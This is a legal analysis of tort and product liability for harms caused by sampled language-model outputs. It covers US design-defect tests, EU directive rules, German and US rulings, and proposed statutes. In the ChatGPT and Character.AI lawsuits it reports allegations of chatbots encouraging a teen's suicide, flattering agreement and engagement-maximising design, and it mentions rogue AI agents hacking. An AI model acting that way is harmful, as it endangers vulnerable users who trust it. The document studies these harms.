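The killed-virus polio vaccine was safer than the live one because it cannot cause polio, but it requires an injection and is less effective at stopping the virus from spreading. Health officials preferred the live vaccine while polio was common. By the 1990s the disease had stopped circulating in the United States and the live vaccine was causing nearly all the remaining cases. The country switched entirely to the killed vaccine in 2000, even though the live one had not become more dangerous. A design that is reasonable in one decade may be hard to defend in the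 next, and alternatives to a given language model are likely to appear much faster.

The two cases also differ in when the chance event happens. The virus mutates inside the patient, where the manufacturer can do nothing about it. A language model samples its answer on the developer's server, so the developer has a moment to check the text for harm before it reaches the user. This gives claimants a much better chance of finding a safer design.

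### Comparing a product with a safer one

The best-known version of the risk-utility test is in section 2(b) of the third Restatement. A design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". The claimant must identify the alternative. Courts consider how likely and how severe the injuries are, what the alternative would cost, and how it would affect the product's usefulness. They may also consider warnings and consumer expectations.

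For a safeguard whose effects can be put in dollars, the test comes down to a comparison:

leaving out the safeguard is a defect if B < L₀ − L₁

where B is the safeguard's yearly cost, including any loss of usefulness, L₀ is the expected loss without it and L₁ is the expected loss with it. Courts rarely do this arithmetic so openly, and some of the quantities resist pricing, but the formula shows what they are comparing. It concerns one change to the design. An assistant that saves thousands of lives can still be defective if a cheap change would have spared ten more people.

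The formula also counts the risk to all users together. In the example, even a one-in-a-million chance of harm costs five cents an answer on average, so a safeguard that removed the whole risk would be worth having if it cost less than that.

In California, where the largest group of chatbot suits is pending, the rule favors claimants more. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This burden matters a good deal when the developer holds nearly all the data on harm rates and the safeguards it tried.

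### Safer designs and what they cost

The most obvious candidate is an output filter, a second model that reads each answer before the user sees it and blocks or rewrites those it classifies as dangerous. Filters are better at catching dangerous statements than dangerous omissions, because recognizing an omission requires knowing what the answer should have contained. They also block good answers by mistake. A filter that wrongly blocked 1 percent of answers would withhold about a million good ones a year to stop at most 100 harmful ones.

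The developer could instead train the assistant to refuse questions about combining medicines. This would have protected the man, but out of every million people who ask his question, 999,999 now get a correct warning and would get a refusal instead. Some of them would take the medicines anyway, so this safeguard could easily injure more people than it protects.

Retrieval is more promising. The software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, so that the model can draw on a reliable source. This adds delay and expense, and the model may still leave out what the source contains, since its answer is still randomly sampled. In a stricter version, ordinary software recognizes the names of the two medicines, looks up the pair in a database of drug interactions and attaches the standard warning without any random sampling. Pharmacists have long used software that does this.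 It is probably the best alternative design for the man to put before a court, but most medical questions can't be answered by looking up a pair of medicines.

Lowering the temperature has less predictable effects. Suppose that 50 of the year's 100 million questions are ones on which the assistant gives a harmful answer 90 percent of the time. These produce 45 of the 100 harmful answers, and the other 55 are flukes on questions that the assistant almost always gets right. Temperature zero would remove the flukes but make the assistant answer all 50 of the bad questions harmfully, so the total would fall from 100 to about 50. If instead all 100 harmful answers came from questions on which the assistant errs 60 percent of the time, temperature zero would raise the total to about 167. A claimant who proposes this design needs to know how the harmful answers are spread across questions. Quality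 may also suffer, since less varied answers suit some tasks badly.

Another option is to draw two answers and compare them. If the man's assistant had done this and the draws were independent, both answers would have left out the warning only once in a trillion times. The developer pays for roughly twice as much computing, and the method doesn't help with questions the model consistently gets wrong.

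Human review of every answer would be far too expensive. If a nurse needed two minutes per answer and cost $60 an hour, checking 100 million answers would cost $200 million a year to prevent $5 million of harm. Reviewing only the riskiest one answer in a thousand would cost $200,000. If those answers included even a tenth of the harmful ones, the reviewers could prevent $500,000 of harm. The main objection would then be the delay for users.

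Sometimes the developer has already built safeguards when the injury happens. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a hypothetical company that has built filters and escalation prompts but leaves them off by default because visible guardrails reduce use of the service. The claimant can then easily prove that an alternative was feasible, and the company's engineers can testify about why the company did not use it. The developer might still win if the safeguards really made the product less useful, but a jury may not sympathize with a decision based on engagement.

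### A filter worth buying, and the harm it misses

Suppose the medical assistant has no filter. It gives 100 harmful answers a year and injures ten people, for an expected loss of $5 million. The best available filter costs $2 million a year and would cut the harm rate by 60 percent, to 40 harmful answers and four injuries, for an expected loss of $2 million. The filter would prevent $3 million of harm at a cost of $2 million, so leaving it out is a design defect.

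The result depends on counting all the costs. If the filter also wrongly blocked a million good answers, and each blocked answer cost a user one dollar in time and trouble, the full cost would be $3 million, equal to the benefit. At two dollars each, the filter would fail the test. Much of the argument in a real case would be about numbers like these, which the developer can measure more easily than the claimant. The claimant must also show that the filter would have caught the answer that caused the injury, since it would have missed four in ten such answers.

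Suppose the developer buys the filter, and it wrongly blocks very little. Four people a year are still injured, at a total cost of $2 million. They can propose further safeguards, and the developer should have added any that would prevent more loss than they cost. But eventually no remaining safeguard passes that test. For example, a court would not require a second filter that cost $1.5 million and stopped half the remaining harm, because it would prevent only $1 million of loss. The four people then have no design claim. An exception for designs so unreasonable that plaintiffs need not show an alternative would not help them either, because nobody could call a useful assistant that unreasonable when its harm rate is even lower than before.

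Under design-defect law alone, people injured by the safest developers' products receive no compensation. There is a respectable case for this result. If no change to the assistant was worth making, the court has nothing to criticize, and users as a group are better off with the assistant than without it. The four injured people are unlikely to find this persuasive, since they bore the harm while everyone else benefited, and the developer could have collected enough to compensate them by charging two cents an answer. The law of manufacturing defects exists for people in roughly this position, and Geistfeld's malfunction rule might cover some of them if the developer's warnings had led them to expect better.

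### Choosing a generative system as the defect

A claimant who finds these comparisons too demanding might instead challenge the decision to use a generative model at all. *When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) develops this idea for legal research. In April 2026 a federal appeals court removed a lawyer from an indigent defendant's appeal and denied the lawyer payment, after the lawyer admitted that CoCounsel, an AI research tool, had invented quotations and misrepresented what cases had decided. Nobody brought the tool's maker, Thomson Reuters, into the case, though the company had advertised CoCounsel as reliable.

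The article's "Architectural Defect Doctrine" would make such a vendor strictly liable. The defect is the vendor's deliberate choice to use a "stochastic generative architecture", a system that samples its answers, for high-stakes legal research when a feasible alternative would fabricate nothing. A lawyer who failed to check the output would share the blame, which would reduce the damages but not end the vendor's liability. The doctrine would appeal to anyone injured by a sampled output because it concerns a human decision that affects every copy, so the claimant does not have to explain why one particular sample went wrong.

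The case for a design defect depends almost entirely on the feasible alternative. A search engine that displays passages from real judgments cannot invent a quotation, but it also cannot summarize or draft, so a court might regard it as a different product. A generative tool that checks every quotation against a database before displaying it is a better candidate, since ordinary software can match text exactly. But that tool still samples its answers, so if it is the safer design, the defect in CoCounsel was the missing check, which the risk-utility test could have dealt with anyway. Matching text also would not catch a misrepresented holding, which was half of the problem.

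The doctrine also puts too much weight on randomness. The same tool at temperature zero would still invent quotations, the same ones each time. The kind of loss is another obstacle, because American courts generally leave purely financial losses from a defective product to contract law, and a lawyer's lost fee is purely financial. Austin Litle and colleagues also argue that the vendor's advertising created an express warranty, which seems a stronger basis for the lawyer's claim.

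In medicine, the doctrine would cover the man's question, because a drug-interaction database can answer it without sampling. It would do little for someone who describes a vague pain and asks what it might be, because no system or doctor answers such questions without error.

### What the *Garcia* order decided

Every design claim so far assumes that the assistant is a product. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* notes that courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as one, particularly when it gives information or advice. The man's claim could fail on this point, as a claim about a book did in *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in the book. It distinguished earlier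 cases about aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass because pilots use them as technical tools. Austin Litle and colleagues group legal research tools with the charts. A medical assistant resembles both the book and the charts, because it gives advice and people use it as a tool.

The best-known ruling on chatbots is the order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Judge Anne Conway issued on May 21, 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to AI characters on the company's app. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, so she had to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true.

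Conway began with the general rule that courts do not treat ideas, images, words or expressions as products. She then relied on a Florida trial court's decision about Lyft's ride-hailing app. A person hit by a Lyft driver had claimed that the app distracted the driver, and the court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than the ideas in it.

Garcia's complaint contained both kinds of allegation. She objected to the sexual conversations and to the characters' remarks about suicide, which are content. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated the app as a product only for the claims about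 its defects.

Some reports made the order sound more final than it was. The legal news service Mealey's reported in *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds* (2025) that a chatbot "constitutes a product under Florida law" and that its outputs "are not protected speech". The first statement leaves out Conway's condition, and the second is wrong because she wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The companies could have raised the question again, but the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order. Other courts may find it persuasive, but it does not bind them.

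Conway's reasoning would also allow more claims than the line she drew between app and expression. Any output is possible only because of how engineers designed the system, so the man could argue that his answer reached him only because the assistant had no drug-interaction check. Under that argument, the line would exclude very few claims.

### The ChatGPT cases in California

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Much of the public attention has gone to what ChatGPT wrote to him. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that when Adam worried his parents would blame themselves, ChatGPT allegedly replied that he did not owe them survival.

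The legal claims are mostly about the system that produced such messages. In November 2025, lawyers for other plaintiffs asked the California courts to handle eight cases together, including the Raines'. In their petition, they argue that ChatGPT's design is unreasonably dangerous and accuse OpenAI of inadequate testing and failure to warn. The features they object to include a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, a heightened tendency to agree with users and constant encouragement to keep talking. Five of the eight cases involve a death, according to the petition as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

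The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted the petition on February 3 and brought twelve cases into the proceeding. OpenAI had supported coordination, and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, had opposed it. The order also suspended further challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team in August and that their suits also name Microsoft as a defendant.

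By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. The families reply that choices such as favoring emotional intimacy over safety are product defects. Whether ChatGPT is a product remains central to the litigation, even though the proceeding is officially titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. More suits are pending elsewhere, including separate complaints that eight state attorneys general announced on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

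### Why claimants avoid the single answer

My Construction Expert's *AI Product Liability* describes a common strategy in which plaintiffs' lawyers define the product as everything the user encounters, including the interface, default settings, guardrails and marketing. Concentrating on design in this way helps them avoid an early fight over whether a particular output is protected expression.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* gives the distinction a theoretical basis. It discusses a suit by the insurer Nippon Life over meritless court filings that ChatGPT allegedly helped to produce. It separates "output liability", which concerns what the AI said, from "architectural negligence", which concerns what the developer allowed the system to say. It prefers the latter and calls output liability "infinite in scope, and practically uninsurable". That seems too strong, since the medical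 assistant's harmful outputs would cost a fairly steady $5 million a year if its harm rate stayed constant. The distinction is also less clear for language models than it looks, because a model without a filter can say anything with some probability, and a court still has to decide what probability of a harmful output is too high.

Design claims suit the ChatGPT cases because the families can point to a pattern of harmful messages. If each message independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the chance of two or more in a conversation of 100 messages would be about five in a billion. When a transcript contains many, something about the system or that conversation must have made them much more likely, and the design is the natural place to look for the cause.

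The man with the medicines can point to only one bad answer, which even an excellent design could produce. The words on his screen are his best evidence, but courts are least willing to treat them as a product. To be safe under Conway's distinction, he has to base his claim on a missing feature, such as the drug-interaction check, and present the answer as its result. Defamation suits are different because the false statement is itself the wrong. For physical injuries, the distinction discourages claimants from using the manufacturing theory, which would have spared them a debate about safer designs.

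### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle by statute whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make every AI system a "covered product" (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). The sponsors' summary (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*) defines an AI system broadly enough to include any software that uses statistical models to make recommendations, so the medical assistant would plainly qualify.

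An injured person could sue a developer for:

- failing to take reasonable care in the product's design;
- failing to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings;
- breaking an express warranty, meaning a specific promise about the product;
- supplying the product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse, for which the developer is strictly liable.

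Lanphear (2025), a lawyer writing on a blog for defense lawyers, points out that the list has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. This may reflect a view that software isn't made in a factory. The bill borrows partly from a model law on product liability but, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes, replaces "manufacturing" with "development or process used to produce". A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, likewise covers design, warnings and express warranties.

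The man would have to use either the design claim or the strict liability claim, and the difference between them could decide his case. The bill requires a claimant to prove a reasonable alternative design when alleging that a product is unreasonably dangerous because of its design "as described in subsection (a)(1)", which is the negligence claim. The requirement does not apply if the design is "manifestly unreasonable". A developer would argue that the requirement covers every complaint about design. A claimant would reply that the strict liability claim is in subsection (a)(4), under which the developer owes compensation even if it "exercised all possible care in the design or distribution" of the product.

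If the claimant's reading is right, the four people the filter failed to protect might recover their $2 million without proposing a better design. They would still have to show a "defective condition", and Lanphear doubts that anyone knows what this means for software. The bill also repeats the third Restatement's malfunction rule, which refers to accidents that "ordinarily" result from a defect. She thinks this rule would be hard to apply to a large model, whose behavior varies with its training data, guardrails and prompts. She considered the bill unlikely to pass as written, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

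## Liability rules that do not ask which kind of defect it was

Under European product law, the man with the two medicines would not have to choose between claiming a manufacturing defect and claiming a design defect, which would make him better off. Courts can also treat an AI's answer as the company's own statement or as the act of its agent. Some scholars and legislators would make AI companies pay for certain injuries whether or not anything was defective.

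### One standard of safety in Europe

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 directive. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it counts software as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a deployer that sells the system under its own name. An app like ChatGPT is therefore a product under EU law, while in California that question is still in dispute.

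Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The same test applies to a cracked bottle and a badly designed one. Courts consider what the public at large may expect, given how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and who its users are. The claimant does not have to propose a safer design, and the manufacturer's care is no defense. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

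As with Geistfeld's consumer-expectations test, the result depends on whether courts judge each answer or the assistant as a whole, and Article 7 does not settle this. The developer owes the full $5 million a year if courts judge each answer, but may owe nothing if they judge the assistant as a whole.

The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede a directive's binding articles, may help the man somewhat. Under recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A notice that one answer in a million omits a serious danger would therefore protect the developer less than it might under Geistfeld's test. The directive also helps the cyclist. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim, and the driver's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes her.

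Recital 32 looks even more useful, but a court could reasonably read it as either covering or excluding the assistant's unexpected answers. It says that a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. However, the passage is about products that learn or acquire new features after sale. The assistant's weights stay the same from one answer to the next, so an answer can surprise the developer even though the model has developed nothing new.

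### Is an answer only "information"?

The developer's best objection comes from recital 13, under which information is not a product and the rules do not cover the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken a similar position in *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a severe skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

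Replacing "minutes" with "hours" is an error a language model can make by drawing one unlikely token, so the case is uncomfortably close to the man's. But the newspaper was printed paper carrying someone's advice, and nothing was wrong with the paper itself, whereas the assistant is software whose only function is to produce answers. Recital 13 expressly includes AI systems and refers to damage that software causes "through its execution", which is how the assistant produced the man's answer.

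Another recital supports him, giving the supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a digital service that counts as a component of a product. If wrong traffic data can make a navigation system defective, information is not always outside the Directive. The man has the better argument, in part because the rule that AI systems are products would have little effect if every harmful text were excluded. Still, like the horseradish reader, he was injured by acting on something he read, and only the Court of Justice can decide how much that matters.

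### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order can require the defendant to compile new documents, so the man could request a summary of how often the assistant left out interaction warnings in testing. Judges must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective.

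The court also presumes a defect if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage. Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle as an example, so Escola could easily have established a defect. The missing warning would be obvious to a pharmacist, but this developer would dispute that it was a defect, and the recital describes cases in which the defect is "undisputed".

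A further presumption helps claimants who face excessive difficulties of proof because a case is technically or scientifically complex. They need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and adds that claimants need not explain how an AI system works. The presumption would be useful to someone who cannot tell why a system failed. It does less for the man, because both sides may agree on what happened but disagree about whether a rate of one in a million is safe enough, which a presumption of fact does not settle.

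Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. The developer can rebut each of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the claimant had swallowed both medicines before he read the answer.

### Risks that nobody could discover

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after release, the relevant period continues until that control ends. A developer that runs its model on its own servers must therefore keep up with scientific knowledge until the day the model gives the answer, not just until release. It also cannot argue that the defect arose after release if software under its control caused the defect.

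The defense looks weak for sampled outputs because developers know the general risk, as the German mineral-water bottlers did. Finland will not allow the defense at all, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation.

The Directive allows no cap on damages and no contract term that excludes liability to the injured person. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Financial loss alone does not qualify, so the lawyer who lost a fee over invented quotations would get nothing. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people but not for money the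 agent loses.

### Does belonging to a risky series suffice?

In *Boston Scientific* (2015), German health insurers sought the cost of replacing pacemakers and implanted defibrillators after the manufacturer reported possible faults in those models. Nobody had shown that the replaced devices were themselves faulty. The Court of Justice held that a court may treat such a device as defective because it belongs to a series with a potential defect. Patients were entitled to expect an especially high level of safety because their lives depended on the devices. Recital 30 now contains a version of this rule for products in the same series as one "already proven to be defective".

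All of the assistant's answers come from one model, so a claimant can easily argue that they share its defects. If one injured user persuades a court that this version of the assistant is defective, the other nine could rely on that finding. But the first claimant still has to show that the risk is abnormally high, and a risk of one in a million may not be. Users who received good answers also cannot claim just because their answers came from the same model, since they suffered no damage, unlike the pacemaker patients, who had undergone surgery.

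### When the new rules apply

European Union member states must pass national laws to put a directive into effect, and the deadline for this one is December 9, 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after December 8, a date the law firm Reed Smith attributes to a recent correction of the published text. In late summer the firm counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and five with no visible progress. Germany published its law on October 27, but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article on an Austrian business blog.

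The delay matters because an individual generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. An Austrian in the man's position would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the national law's wording allows. The 1985 rules also continue to govern products already on the market. An assistant launched in 2025 stays under them until the developer replaces or substantially modifies it, though developers release new models so often that few assistants will remain under the old rules for long.

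In 2022, the European Commission put forward a companion proposal that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in an October 2026 debate, while center-right members replied that Europe needs less regulation (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

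### Google's AI Overviews as Google's own words

A court in Munich has applied to AI the idea that a newspaper is responsible for what it prints. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a German publisher and the German word for "scam". The AI Overview, a summary that Google displays above its search results, described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The system had confused the publisher with other companies, and the first source it cited did not mention the publisher.

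In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google not to repeat most of the accusations, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. German courts usually hold search engines liable for other people's pages only after someone reports an obvious violation. The judges refused to extend this protection to an overview because it organizes material in its own way and can make claims that appear in none of the linked pages. They considered the overview Google's own content because only Google controls the algorithms.

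Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that a company is not normally excused just because readers can check its statements, and that an overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The man could give the same reply to a developer who told him to ask a pharmacist.

Google also said that the accusations had disappeared after it revised the system. The court found this insufficient because it could not reliably rule out a recurrence (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, 2026). A company whose system samples its answers can hardly ever rule out a recurrence completely. But in this case similar accusations had appeared repeatedly, on January 20, January 26 and February 10, the last time after the publisher had complained. The court left open whether Google had to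 check the overview before receiving a complaint, so the ruling gives little guidance on a false statement that appears only once.

The ruling also concerns an injunction, for which German law requires no fault. The man wants compensation, and outside the product liability rules he would generally have to prove that the developer was at least negligent. If the answer is treated as the developer's own statement, the developer cannot blame the authors of its training data, but that does not make the developer strictly liable.

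German courts have not agreed on the principle either. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that are consistent with Munich's, and the Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. But on June 1 a Berlin court refused to attribute AI search summaries to the search engine's operator in a trademark and unfair competition case. It reasoned that users see them as summaries of other people's websites (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). In June, Google was preparing to appeal the Munich ruling (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026).

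### *Starbuck v. Google* and the problem of fault

American defamation law requires fault. A private person must usually prove at least negligence, and a public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This is hard to prove for a sampled output, because no employee knows in advance what the model will write.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware, saying that its former chatbot, Bard, had falsely accused him of sexual assault. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams let the case proceed. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. She did not decide whether Google is liable.

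Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and says the chatbot told him so. Adams declined to dismiss this theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. The theory seems weak, since a chatbot's explanation of its own programming is another sampled output and may be different the next time he asks. An ignored complaint is better evidence of fault. If the false statement keeps appearing after the victim reports it, the company can no longer say it did not know. But if a statement appears only once in a million answers, the victim may never find out about it, and the company may have nothing specific to fix.

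Developers can also point to their disclaimers. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon established that the story was false. The court's approach to warnings was nearly the opposite of the Munich court's. The Georgia court also found no proof of negligence.

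The other defense is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". This is why a social network is not normally liable for its users' posts. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A developer whose model composes a sentence appears to fit that definition, so the sentence would not come from "another" provider. The defense is more plausible when a chatbot accurately quotes a web page. The man's assistant wrote its own answer, so Section 230 probably would not protect the developer.

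Defamation law does not help him because the answer contained nothing false about him. The closest American rule makes people liable for physical injuries caused by false information they gave negligently, so he would again need to show what the developer should have done differently.

### The assistant as the company's agent

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of the person or organization that deploys them. A company is responsible for its human writers' mistakes and bound by contracts its representatives sign, so replacing those people with software should not relieve it of responsibility. Otherwise companies would have a reason to replace people with AI just to avoid lawsuits.

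The essay's main precedent is a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay, but it did so on ordinary negligence grounds, finding that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

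A true agency rule would go further. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee well. Courts judge the employee's conduct on the occasion in question, so a pharmacist who correctly warns 999,999 customers and carelessly forgets the next one is negligent toward that customer. Under this rule, the answer the man received would fall below the standard despite the assistant's excellent record, because a careful pharmacist would have mentioned the danger.

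This rule would also limit the developer's liability to answers that no careful professional would give. Someone who described a vague pain and received a wrong but reasonable suggestion would have no claim, since a careful doctor might have suggested the same thing.

Negligence is difficult to apply to software because it is a failing of people, and software is not a person. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats computer programs as their users' tools, not as agents. Courts would have to apply a human standard of care to a machine's output. They could do so, but it would be a real change in the law.

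Agency law also directs claims to whoever deploys the system. If a hospital offers the assistant to patients, the hospital is liable first, though it may have no control over the model or its temperature. If the man uses a personal agent that orders medicines for him, he may be the one who deployed it. Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility when an AI agent makes a purchase that its user does not want. Ordinary agency law could bind the user to that purchase, so it protects outsiders much better than it protects users from their own agents.

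Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would generally leave courts to decide such matters under existing law. He argues that general rules on harm, fraud and contracts have outlasted many new technologies, and that special statutes tend to favor the large companies that help shape them. Existing rules can be made to cover the man's answer, but the outcome is hard to predict. The man wins if the judge compares the assistant to a pharmacist and may well lose if the judge compares it to a book, and it could take years of cases to learn which comparison courts will adopt.

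### Paying for injuries without a defect

Many tort scholars think it will ordinarily be infeasible to prove negligence or a defect when AI causes harm, as Geistfeld noted in The ALI Adviser in June 2026. One response is *enterprise liability*, under which a business pays for the injuries its activity causes, regardless of fault. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes that developers and deployers of products such as autonomous vehicles, medical AI and robots pay for all physical injuries arising out of the use of those products.

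Logue sets three conditions for such a rule. First, the business must be able to avoid the harm more cheaply than anyone else, and liability must be able to influence its behavior. Second, consumers must be hard to influence. He thinks they are, partly because their health insurers do not charge them more for using risky AI products. Third, the remaining risk must be insurable, with injuries that happen to people separately instead of all at once.

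The medical assistant mostly meets these conditions. The developer can add a drug-interaction check, while the man had no way to recognize a bad answer. The assistant's ten separate injuries a year are also insurable, unless a faulty update harms many users at once.

Logue would put the system into a federal statute modeled on workers' compensation. Officials would award benefits from a fixed schedule, and injured people would lose the right to sue under state law. The man would be paid faster and have to prove much less, though he might receive less than the $500,000 a court would award.

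It is hard to decide which injuries arise out of the use of a medical assistant, because many of its users are already ill. Suppose one answer in 100,000 comes shortly before a medical emergency that would have happened anyway. That makes 1,000 such emergencies a year, compared with the ten injuries that the assistant causes. To tell them apart, officials would have to read the answers and decide which were wrong. This would bring back some of the arguments about defects that the scheme was meant to avoid. The problem does not arise when a robot crushes someone's hand, because the robot clearly caused the injury.

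Financial advice fails Logue's third condition because a market fall affects many customers together, so an AI adviser liable for their losses would face all the claims at once. Logue would instead hold financial AI to a heightened duty of care and a duty of loyalty, with strict liability for failures of execution. If the system recommended shares that later lost value, the customer would have to show that the advice was careless or disloyal. If it sold 10,000 shares when the customer had asked it to sell 1,000, the company would have to pay however careful it had been. Sampling can produce either kind of mistake, but execution errors like this one don't depend on the market, so Logue's objection to insuring market losses doesn't apply to them.

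Several senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability over the misuse of advanced models, with cyberattacks by rogue AI agents as a leading concern, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The SAFE AI Act, a congressional discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

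No one intended the assistant to leave out the warning, but the man was its user, not a third party. The cyclist was a third party, but a court might not treat a written answer to someone else as an action against her. The clause fits an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer much better than a chatbot that gives bad advice.

| Route | What the injured person must prove | The man's likely result |
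|---|---|---|
| EU Directive | Damage, less safety than the public may expect, and a causal link, with presumptions to help | Good if the court judges the answer, poor if it judges the whole assistant |
| Company's own statement | For compensation, a false statement, harm and fault; a German injunction requires no fault | Poor without evidence of carelessness |
| Operator's agent | An answer that a careful human in the same role would not have given, and resulting harm | Good, if courts accept the comparison |
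| Enterprise liability | A physical injury arising out of the system's use | Good, with benefits from a fixed schedule |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Harm to a third party from a model's unintended action | Poor, because he was the user |

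## Proving that a safer system would have prevented the harm

A claimant who sues for negligence or a design defect has to prove that the developer should have offered a safer system and that the safer system would have prevented the injury. Courts usually apply the *but-for test*, under which a fault causes an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. In American civil cases, the claimant must show that the safer system would more likely than not have prevented the injury, meaning a probability above 50 percent.

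Herbosch explains that even a well-made AI system sometimes gives a harmful answer, so the victim of a badly made one can't easily show that better work would have prevented the harm. The problem is smaller under strict liability, where the claimant has to connect the injury to the defect but not to the developer's conduct. If the answer the man received counts as a manufacturing defect, he only has to show that he would not have taken both medicines if it had properly warned him, not that a filter would have caught the error.

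In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, the law professor Anat Lior tells Douglas that much of the difficulty comes from the opacity of AI models and the many people who help build and run them. Sampling adds a difficulty that would remain even if one company built and ran the whole system and a court could inspect every weight.

### Drawing the answer again

To apply the but-for test, a court imagines the same events without the fault. If the developer had trained the assistant slightly better, the software would have sampled a new answer to the man's question, and a new answer almost always includes the warning. On this reading, better training would have prevented his injury with a probability of more than 99.9999 percent. But almost any other change, such as an extra comma in his question, would have been about as likely to prevent it.

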